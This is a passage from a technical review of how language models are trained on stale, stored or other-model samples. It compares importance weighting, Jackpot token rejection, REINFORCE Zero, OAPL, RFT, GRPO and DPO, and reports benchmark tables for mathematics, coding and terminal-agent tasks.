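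In the main tests, the sampler was always the model the learner started from in that round. With an unrelated sampler, q/m for a long wrong answer would usually be close to zero, and TOPR would then be little different from fine-tuning on the correct answers. That would be safe, but it would lose the benefit of the wrong answers. Le Roux and colleagues did train an 8-billion-parameter model to check MATH solutions using examples from a related 70-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, partly because it stopped giving verdicts that the software could not read, which had made up 34.2% of the total.

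### Accepting and rejecting tokens

Instead of giving sampled tokens unequal weights, a method can discard some of them so that the rest look more like the learner's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Jackpot*, keep each sampled token with probability

min(1, q/(λm))

where q and m are now the two models' probabilities for that token, and λ controls how strict the test is. They use λ = 1, so the method keeps every token that the learner likes at least as much as the sampler does.

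Suppose the sampler gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learner gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Jackpot keeps the first token 57% of the time and always keeps the other two. Overall, it keeps 70% of the sampled tokens, in proportions of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. These are closer to the learner's probabilities, so the remaining importance weights are less extreme, at 0.7 for the first token and 1.4 for the others instead of 0.57 and 2. Setting λ = 2 would match the learner's probabilities exactly but keep only half the tokens.

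An exact match is rarely practical because λ would have to be at least as large as the biggest ratio among more than 100,000 possible tokens, which would mean rejecting almost everything. Jackpot therefore matches the distribution only partially and corrects some of the remaining difference with capped weights. For any given share of tokens kept, its rule brings the distribution as close as possible to the learner's, as measured by KL divergence. But it can't supply good tokens that the sampler never wrote. It also shares the main weakness of token weights, because a rejected token is left out of the training calculation but stays in the text, where it influences everything after it.

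To test the method on mathematics, the researchers generated a large batch of answers and made 64 or 128 updates before refreshing the sampler. The AIME scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem.

| Learner | Updates per batch | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | On-policy training | 81.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | No added correction | 71.2% | 14.0% |
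| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | Capped weights, adjusted | 79.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | Jackpot | 80.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 128 | No added correction | 60.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 128 | Capped weights, adjusted | 19.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 128 | Jackpot | 80.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64 | No added correction | 77.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64 | Capped weights, adjusted | 82.6% | 24.6% |
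| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64 | Jackpot | 83.1% | 26.9% |

At 64 updates, Jackpot scored only slightly higher than adjusted capped weights, and with the 4-billion-parameter model it scored lower on two other tests. At 128 updates, capped weights failed from the beginning, while Jackpot lost almost no performance. The scores are each run's best within a fixed number of examples, so they do not reflect later collapses. Even the on-policy run crashed when it reached that number.

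Jackpot was less successful with a different model as the sampler. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 18.1% to 33.9% after 40 steps, then fell to 13.4% by step 70. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy peaked at 33.3% and fell to 5.7%, while with capped weights it peaked at 32.5% and reached zero by step 60. With a sampler specialised in mathematics, Jackpot's accuracy peaked at 29.4% and fell to 2.9%. Jackpot delayed the collapse in both cases but did not prevent it, so a team using it would have to stop training before accuracy fell.

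### Separating lag from numerical mismatch

A sampler can differ from the learner because its weights are older or because its software calculates slightly different probabilities. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, argue that importance weights handle the first difference well but not the second. Lag, the number of updates between the sampler's weights and the learner's, changes the ratios smoothly, while numerical mismatch makes them fluctuate. If the generating software records a probability of 0.50 for a token and the training software calculates 0.52 from the same weights, the ratio is 1.04, and the token is reweighted as if the model had changed.

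Their method, REINFORCE Zero, first removes the mismatch by making both programs perform the same calculations in the same order, so that identical model weights always give identical probabilities. The method then multiplies each token's contribution by its ordinary importance weight, with no clipping and no rejected samples. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates, with lags of 2 and 8 in mathematics and 64 in tasks where the model used tools. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), another method for training on outdated samples, used a lag of about 4 for long reasoning and 8 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

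REINFORCE Zero completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as a system that waited for fresh samples before every update. Making the calculations match slows generation, by 8.7% on the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. That is modest given that Ryabinin had said two months earlier that eliminating the mismatch entirely was impractical.

The result suggests that some failures blamed on old samples came from the software. Clipping may still be useful at high lag for teams that have not aligned their programs, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Stable Asynchrony*, clipping and masking help at low lag, but no existing version is reliable at high lag. The paper's method instead reduces the variance of the gradient. It remained stable with samples 128 steps old, and on a long tool-use task it reached the same results as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. OAPL, which Ritter and colleagues used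 at lags above 400, does not use importance weights.

A sampler that lags by 64 or 128 updates is still a recent copy of the learner. The difference between the two depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, and reinforcement learning usually makes small ones. When the candidates come from another model, matching software does not help, because the weights are different and the ratios are large from the first update. A team can still fine-tune on the other model's winners without correction, and can reduce the mismatch beforehand by selecting candidates that already have a reasonable probability under the learner.

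## Held-out results with candidates from an earlier copy of the same model

Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of its own correct answers can leave it barely better at new problems, even when reinforcement learning on the same prompts improves it a lot. Chaudhry found this with Qwen3-4B-Base and artificial counting problems. In one problem, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median.

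For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 candidates per prompt from the untrained model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO generated new answers before each of its 300 updates. With 100 prompts, both methods drew 19,200 answers in total. The main test had 300 new problems of the same kind, and a second test had 200 harder ones, with wider ranges and six to eight steps instead of two to five. The models answered greedily, which means always choosing the most probable next token. An answer that reached 4,352 tokens without finishing counted as wrong. The scores for trained models are averages over three runs:

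| Training | Prompts | Main test | Harder test | Unfinished answers on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| RFT, one frozen draw | 100 easy | 65.9% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| RFT, one frozen draw | 100 mixed | 69.6% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| RFT, one frozen draw | 73 selected | 66.9% | 28.5% | 14.8% |
| RFT, three rounds | 73 selected | 70.1% | 28.8% | 15.0% |
| GRPO | 100 easy | 74.3% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
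| GRPO | 100 mixed | 78.8% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 73 selected | 77.8% | 31.5% | 34.8% |

The selected prompts are the ones in the mixed set that the untrained model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. RFT on one frozen draw never changed accuracy on the main test by more than 2.3 points, although Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each set of prompts. GRPO gained at least 7 points with a single recipe from earlier work.

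To see how much of the difference came from fresh candidates, Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the selected prompts. The second and third rounds used candidates from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO.

That 30% is only a rough estimate of the effect of freshness. GRPO refreshed its answers 300 times and RFT only three, so refreshing RFT's answers more often might have closed more of the gap. GRPO also learned from wrong answers, used a learning rate five times as high, and drew 19,200 answers, compared with 14,016 for the three rounds of RFT. Any of these differences could explain part of the remaining 70%. Freshness may also not account for all of the 3.2 points, because the three-round version made 18% more updates than the one-round version and trained on 18% more correct answers. Re-evaluating the same model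 on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

Keeping every correct answer may also have limited RFT's gains. Only 7% of its training answers from the mixed set came from hard prompts, yet hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's improvement with that set. GRPO raised accuracy on the hard third of the main test from 29% to 58%, while one-draw RFT left it between 23% and 30%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not test this. Best-of-N training already has such a limit, so it might do better than RFT on the same frozen draw.

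A shortage of correct answers does not explain the gap. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, the GRPO models about 96%, and the one-draw RFT models 94% to 96%. These differences are too small to mean much with 100 problems. On a single random attempt, however, GRPO raised average accuracy from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, making the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Fine-tuning on a frozen sampler's correct answers did not make the learner nearly as reliable, even though the sampler can find correct answers to almost all such problems.

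The harder test is inconclusive because the GRPO models wrote longer answers and often ran out of tokens. Either method could be ahead, depending on how many unfinished answers would have been right. After seeing the results, Chaudhry doubled the token limit and tested some of the models again. GRPO's lead over one-draw RFT on the selected prompts grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one. The three-round version closed only 3.1 points (about 21%) of the first gap and 0.8 points (about 7%) of the second. Even with the doubled limit, the GRPO models failed to finish between 11% and 31% of the harder problems.

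### Changing the candidates' age but not the loss

A cleaner test of freshness keeps the loss (the quantity that training minimises) the same and varies only the point at which the sampler generates the answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, using plain fine-tuning on successful answers. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already solved 93.0% of MATH-500. For each training question, they drew eight answers and kept those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens.

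One version drew new answers for every update. The other generated enough answers for 50 updates, trained on them in a single pass, and repeated this seven times. With fresh answers, the model's reasoning quickly became shorter and the model stayed accurate. In the main experiments, the on-policy method cut the average MATH-500 answer from 4,132 tokens to 1,178, and accuracy was 91.4%. With stored answers, the reasoning became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

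This is good evidence for fresh candidates in a method close to best-of-N, since both versions used the same loss and filter. But the method had an unusual aim, which was to shorten answers. Once a model has learned to write shorter answers, its new samples are shorter too, whereas stored ones keep their old length. That could explain why answers shortened more slowly with stored candidates, but not why accuracy fell. The method was also sensitive to its settings, so the version with stored answers might have needed different ones. At sampling temperatures below 1.0, for example, answers became too short and accuracy dropped or even collapsed. The comparison covers one model and one test.

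Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closest to varying both the age of the answers and the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, using DPO with one correct and one wrong answer per prompt. The sampler was either the starting model throughout or a copy of the learner that they refreshed every 100, 10 or 1 updates. They also ran GRPO with fresh answers. Each score is the average accuracy over 50 answers per problem:

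| Loss | Sampler refreshed | NuminaMath | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33.9% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | Never | 36.4% | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 39.3% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 39.4% | 57.2% | 31.4% |
| DPO | Every update | 39.6% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | Every update | 38.8% | 58.1% | 33.6% |

On MATH-500, the model scored 5.0 points lower when the sampler was never refreshed than when it was refreshed at every update. Training on the frozen sampler's answers still produced a little over half of the fully on-policy gain. Switching from DPO to GRPO with fresh answers changed the score by only 0.6 points. Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update.

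The same researchers found a larger difference when a reward model scored answers to ordinary chat requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, DPO won 53.2% of comparisons when the sampler was frozen, 81.6% when they refreshed it every 10 updates, and 83.1% when they refreshed it after every update. Refreshing it every 100 updates was too unstable to use here. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so the model had gone through all of them after 32 updates.

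The mathematics table has no result for GRPO on stored answers because Lanchantin and colleagues did not run it. DPO compares the learner with a reference model, which could change along with the sampler, so the DPO runs may differ in more than how fresh the answers are. GRPO and DPO both use wrong answers, which best-of-N training ignores.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on both stored and fresh answers in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. The model scored 94.0% on GSM8K before training, 87.3% after training on stored answers, and 93.7% after training on fresh ones. But a different model had written the stored answers, and the two runs used different learning rates and numbers of updates. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, which would train on stored and fresh answers, with and without the wrong ones, and keep everything else equal.

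Smaller delays have given mixed results. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that making 16 updates on each batch of answers instead of 4 lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy with every algorithm tested. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing older answers slowed Qwen3-8B's progress over the first 400 updates. In *Humanline* (2025), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned more slowly when it generated answers only every 12 to 24 updates, but caught up with on-policy training within 1,000 updates. That run used a modified form of GRPO.

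Some of the apparent harm from old answers may therefore be a delay in learning, which looks permanent if training stops early. The choice of loss function may also matter. Standard GRPO clips many old answers and DPO has no such cutoff, which may be why a gap of 100 updates did little harm to DPO when a gap of 16 hurt GRPO-style methods.

### Many updates on one pool in mathematics

Some models do improve when trained on one frozen pool of answers. Lu and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. They sampled eight answers from it for each of 6,068 difficult questions and dropped the questions it always or never solved. They also removed very long correct answers, which left 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong answers. They then trained the model on this pool for 800 updates, or a little over three passes.

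The loss multiplied each answer's reward, +1 or −1, by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, therefore counts as 0.99 rather than 0.007, the product of those probabilities. The mean cannot fall below zero, so training can gain only a limited amount by making a wrong answer less likely, whereas it could keep lowering log q(y) forever.

Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so the gains equal about 1.6 and 0.4 problems, though Lu and colleagues averaged over 32 answers per problem. The answers also became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025, so the model used more computation per problem.

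The experiment included no on-policy run for comparison and no run that used only the correct answers. It shows that an already strong model can improve by training on its own stored answers, but not that fresh ones would have worked less well. Lu and colleagues expect frozen data to work best for such models, because a model trained on it cannot keep discovering better solutions.

Training on the same pool eventually does harm. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, drew 16 answers to each of 1,000 challenging mathematics problems and made many updates on them. Accuracy improved quickly at first, but the full benefit took dozens of updates. After that, the learner's probabilities moved far from the sampler's, the learner's choices became less varied, and accuracy levelled off or fell. Late in training, even correct answers could become much less probable.

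How much a model learned from the pool depended heavily on the loss. These scores are averages over five competition-level tests, and for each loss the researchers trained until performance began to decline:

| Loss, using the same answers | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| PPO | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| GRPO | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| SAPO | 69.9% | 76.2% |
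| Cross-entropy | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| Cross-entropy, then distillation | 73.3% | 77.7% |

SAPO is like GRPO but reduces the influence of outdated tokens gradually instead of cutting it off. The cross-entropy method trains the log of q(y)/m(y) to predict whether an answer is correct. Once the prediction is confidently right, the answer has little further effect. The Qwen model gained 0.5 points from the stored answers with GRPO and 4.4 with cross-entropy. A poor result with one loss therefore does not prove that the answers are of little use.

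The 4.4-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues chose their settings using one of the five tests, HMMT February 2025. The Qwen model gained 11.6 points on that test. On the other four, cross-entropy raised its average by about 2.7 points.

The distillation stage is meant to keep the gains without the drift. The heavily trained model serves as the teacher for another copy of the starting model, which trains briefly on the same stored answers. Training favors the tokens that the teacher has made more probable, and clipping limits how much the copy can change.

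This made little difference after one pool but a large difference after several. Averaged over three tests, the Qwen model scored 73.8% after training with cross-entropy on the first pool, and only 74.0% after continuing on a second pool generated by the new model. A run that continued from another checkpoint fell from 70.6% to 68.4%. With distillation after each pool, the score rose from 71.1% to 73.6% and then to 76.4%. So generating new candidates was not enough when the learner had already drifted too far.

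Chen and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with on-policy GRPO. Its score on HMMT February 2025 rose from 56.0% to 57.2% after 25 updates, then fell to 53.2% after 50. This baseline may have been weak, because Ritter and colleagues improved the same model with GRPO.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) looked for the cause of such collapses by making 1,024 updates on each batch instead of the usual four or so. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early with standard clipping because so many tokens had moved outside the clipping limits. With much looser clipping, it learned quickly and then collapsed.

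Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to the later parts of wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer begins with a bad assumption and continues with ordinary algebra. Training soon makes the bad assumption very unlikely, so the learner would almost never reach the algebra. But GRPO weights each token separately, and the algebra is still fairly probable given the text before it, so training keeps lowering the probability of those steps.

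Ignoring the text after very unlikely tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the tokens themselves did not. The final method drops an entire wrong answer once any of its tokens becomes less than one ten-thousandth as probable as it was under the sampler. With this rule and looser clipping, the researchers generated answers only four times in 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times for standard GRPO.

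Average accuracy on several mathematics tests matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO for four of five models, and training was about 1.5 times as fast on average. Best-of-N training cannot collapse in this way because it never trains against wrong answers. However, the TOPR experiments suggest that ignoring wrong answers lowers accuracy.

Ritter and colleagues' OAPL takes a different approach to old answers by giving each one a target probability. For an answer y with reward r(y), training aims for

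β log(q(y)/m(y)) = r(y) − V

where V = β log(average of exp(r/β)) over the answers to the same prompt, and β controls how far the learner should move from the sampler. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. Then V is about 0.36. A correct answer should become 1.90 times as probable as it was under the sampler, and a wrong one 0.70 times as probable. If the wrong answer falls below that target, training raises it again. (The experiments used two separate values of β, which this example leaves out.)

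Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the sampler every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with importance weights and answers at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Training also remained stable when they refreshed the sampler only every 100 updates.

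Each score is the average, over three runs, of the best test accuracy each run reached, so both methods look better than they would at a checkpoint chosen in advance. The methods differed in their loss as well as the age of their answers. The result shows that training on old answers can be competitive with training on nearly fresh ones if the loss is suitable. There was no OAPL run with fresh answers, though, and OAPL might have done better with them.

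Ritter and colleagues also found that both methods improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in up to 256 attempts. Chaudhry saw no improvement at 64 attempts, but the untrained model already solved 98% of those problems, so there was almost no room to improve.

### Stored answers for programming

The evidence from programming is thinner. Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL by trying to reproduce DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a version of GRPO. Both models started from the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers drew eight programs for each training prompt, removed the prompts with no correct program, and trained on the rest for about 400 updates without drawing new programs from the updated model. They then used the trained model to answer 4,000 of the prompts and made four training passes over those answers.

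On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts. Its training used about 200,000 generated programs, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or about 580,000 if each of DeepCoder's shorter early answers counts as half.

This comparison has more uncontrolled differences than the one in mathematics, because another team trained DeepCoder with its own procedure. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared their model with a lower score they measured themselves. The experiment still shows that two large batches of answers can be enough to train a competitive coding model. Bagirov and colleagues used much fresher answers for their max@k results on code.

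Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the loss matters for code when the data never change. Their stored answers were programs by human authors, not samples from an earlier copy of the learner. The policy-gradient method below weights each program as GRPO does, so it also learns from incorrect ones. These are single-attempt scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on three levels of APPS+ and on MBPP, a test of basic Python:

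| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 63.2% |
| Policy gradient | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% | 64.0% |

Fine-tuning worked better than the policy gradient on introductory problems but worse on harder ones. On competition problems, the policy gradient also raised the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 8.2% to 11.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 6.3%. Neither method helped on MBPP, where the starting model was already much stronger.

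The pattern was different for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its introductory score from 0.03% to 1.94%, but the same policy gradient reached only 0.07%. A version that gave every program a positive weight, with larger weights for correct ones, reached 1.67%. A model that can hardly write a correct program yet may gain little from training that makes other people's mistakes less likely. Wu and colleagues compared these losses with each other but not with on-policy training, so their results don't measure the value of fresh answers.

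### Tests unlike the training problems

Most of these experiments trained and tested models on similar material, such as one set of competition problems and then another. Chaudhry also tested the counting models on 500 problems from GSM8K, whose everyday word problems look quite different:

| Training on counting problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 88.0% |
| RFT, one frozen draw | 90.9–91.9% |
| RFT, three rounds | 92.1% |
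| GRPO | 92.7–93.3% |
| GRPO, rewarded only for answer format | 93.2% |

The last model got a reward for finishing its answer and stating it explicitly, whether or not the answer was right. It did as well on GSM8K as the models trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct answers. The improvement on GSM8K may therefore have little to do with better reasoning, and it is weak evidence of whether frozen or fresh candidates transfer better. On the counting problems, the format reward lowered greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7%.

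A model trained on fresh answers can still lose other skills. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model only on chat requests, with new answers for every update, its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together raised the score to 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from training on mathematics alone. In this case, the choice of prompts affected the mathematics score far more than the age of the answers did.

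## Held-out results with candidates from a different model

A correct answer from one model can teach a learner much more than a correct answer to the same question from another. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, collected answers to 1.89 million questions from three models, sampling each model repeatedly until an answer passed an automatic check. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each model's answers:

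| Sampler | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3% | 72.2% | 98.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4% | 62.2% | 93.9% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 52.8% | 95.8% | 57.0% |

All the answers passed the same check, yet the AIME 2025 scores differ by up to 19.4 points, or about six of the 30 problems. One possible reason is that AM-Thinking-v1, which the same team developed, started from the same base model as the learner, so its answers may have been easier for the learner to imitate. Its answers also varied more in length. The learner trained on them wrote about 18,200 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, compared with 13,500 for the one trained on R1's answers, so some of its lead may come from longer reasoning.

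### A weaker sampler with more attempts

A weaker model can be a better source of training answers than a stronger one if it can make many more attempts with the same compute. Many teams at the time took training answers from the strongest model they could afford. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, at equal compute. Generating a token takes compute roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the smaller model can write three answers for each one from the larger model. The researchers drew three answers per problem from the small model and one from the large one, or 30 and 10 with a larger compute budget. They kept every answer with the correct final result, so this was RFT.

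Three attempts by the small model are often more likely to include a correct answer than one attempt by the large model. If the large model solves a problem 40% of the time and the small one 20%, three attempts by the small model include a correct answer 49% of the time. On a harder problem, where the rates are 4% and 1%, three attempts by the small model succeed only 3% of the time, so the large model is the better choice. The small model's advantage also shrinks as the budget grows, because both models eventually solve most of the problems they can solve.

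On MATH, the small model's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) was 11% higher with the small budget and 6% higher with the large one. The small model also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, respectively. But when the researchers read 50 accepted solutions from each model, the share with faulty reasoning was 7% higher for the small model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. One accepted solution wrongly listed 1, 3 and 6, which multiply to 18, as the only dice values with a product of 180. It still reached the correct probability because it happened to count the right number of outcomes.

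Bansal and colleagues trained three learners on each set of answers. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy from using the small model's answers instead of the large model's:

| Learner | MATH, small budget | MATH, large budget | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | none |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

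These differences are modest. For example, a relative gain of 6% on an accuracy of 30% is 1.8 percentage points. The most surprising result is in the last row, where Gemma2-27B learned more from a weaker model's answers than from its own. However, its own answers were sampled only once, before training, so the result does not show how answers resampled during training would have compared. The faulty reasoning did not seem to spread to the learners. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers used as a judge, found bad reasoning about equally often in learners trained on either model's answers.

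To test transfer, the researchers evaluated the MATH-trained learners on Functional MATH, a benchmark that changes the values in MATH problems. Training on the small model's answers gave a relative gain of 5.8% to 6.5% for Gemma-7B and 2.5% to 4.5% for Gemma2-9B, but made little difference for Gemma2-27B. Because these are new versions of familiar problems, the results are weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of mathematics.

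The coding results were mixed. The learners trained on programs for 324 basic Python problems from MBPP and were tested on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks. With the small budget, Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B learned more from the small model's programs, and Gemma2-27B learned about equally well from either model's. With the large budget, the two samplers had similar coverage, and Gemma-7B learned more from the large model's programs, while Gemma2-9B still learned more from its own programs.

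The smaller model's advantage depended on its extra attempts and on a reliable check of the answers. When both models wrote one answer per problem, the large model's answers produced better learners. Without the known solutions, more than 65% of the answers from both Gemma models were wrong, and filtering with a language model as judge still left about 25% wrong. The large model's answers were slightly better for training both with and without the judge. With Google's Gemini models, the cheaper model's answers still produced better learners without known solutions, but two of the learners did better with five unfiltered answers per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

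In one test, Bansal and colleagues took 30 answers per MATH problem from Gemma2-9B and kept either every correct answer or just one per problem. Keeping one is best-of-30 with a verifier that breaks ties arbitrarily. All three learners did better when trained on every correct answer, but training on one correct answer out of 30 was still better than training on a single attempt kept only if it was correct. Chaudhry's suggestion of limiting the number of answers per prompt may therefore work best if the limit allows several, which would keep some variety without letting easy problems dominate the training data.

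### Stronger models are not always better samplers

Some weaker models produce better training answers than stronger ones, even without extra attempts. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters separately on each set of answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a GPT model compares chat answers with a baseline's.

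Gemma-2-9b-it was a better sampler than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every learner, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. But Qwen2.5-72B, also a large model, was one of the two best samplers overall. Learners also tended to do better with answers from their own model family. On a second set of instructions, GPT-4's answers gave an average score of 5.7%, compared with 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were shorter and the judges prefer long ones, so the gap may reflect the judges' preference for length more than what the learner knew.

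The researchers also ran a small test of strict off-policy best-of-N, including the random control that Lambert recommends. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers per instruction and a reward model ranked them. Scores are averages over the two chat tests:

| Training answer | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Random | 13.8% | 16.8% |
| Worst of five | 12.0% | 15.1% |

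Choosing the best answer gained less than a point over choosing at random, while choosing the worst lost more than 1.5 points. The reward model was evidently better at identifying poor answers than exceptional ones, at least among five candidates. For the Llama model, changing the sampler could change the score by several points, far more than selection did.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models write a long solution to each of 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each set. They repeated the generation and training three times. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500:

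| Sampler | Sampler's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 54.1% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

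Llama-3.1-8B learned as much from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as from R1, which has 671 billion. GPT-OSS-120B was slightly better at mathematics than the Qwen model, but its answers were much worse for training every learner. Sharing a model family may help the Qwen learners, but it can't explain why the Llama model also learned well from Qwen's answers.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), from a project that builds public training sets for reasoning models, reports a similar result. Models trained on answers from QwQ-32B did better than models trained on answers from R1, by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on several benchmarks, including by 9% on one coding test.

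A study of coding agents looked for the cause. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, collected 8,100 successful attempts from each of four models at the same tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer's terminal. They tested the samplers and the learners on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Sampler | Sampler's own score | Average turns per task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
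|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The best and worst agents swapped places when ranked as samplers. Claude usually finished in a few turns (rounds of commands and output), while DeepSeek more often looked at a file or folder before changing it. To test whether these checks mattered, the researchers left some of DeepSeek's turns out of the training loss. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 20.6% to 19.1% when they left out random turns, and to 17.2% when they left out the same number of turns in which DeepSeek inspected something it was about to change.

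When DeepSeek had solved a task several times, training on its shortest successful attempts produced better models than training on its longest. A verifier that scores only the final result would accept an attempt with or without the useful checks, so best-of-N would not favor the more instructive one.

### R1's answers compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for an outside sampler is DeepSeek's comparison of two ways to train Qwen2.5-32B. In one, the company applied GRPO for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, code and science problems. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model wrote more than 5 million answers in total. In the other, it fine-tuned the same base model for two to three passes over the 800,000 selected examples from R1's own training. These are the single-attempt scores in *DeepSeek-R1*:

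| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

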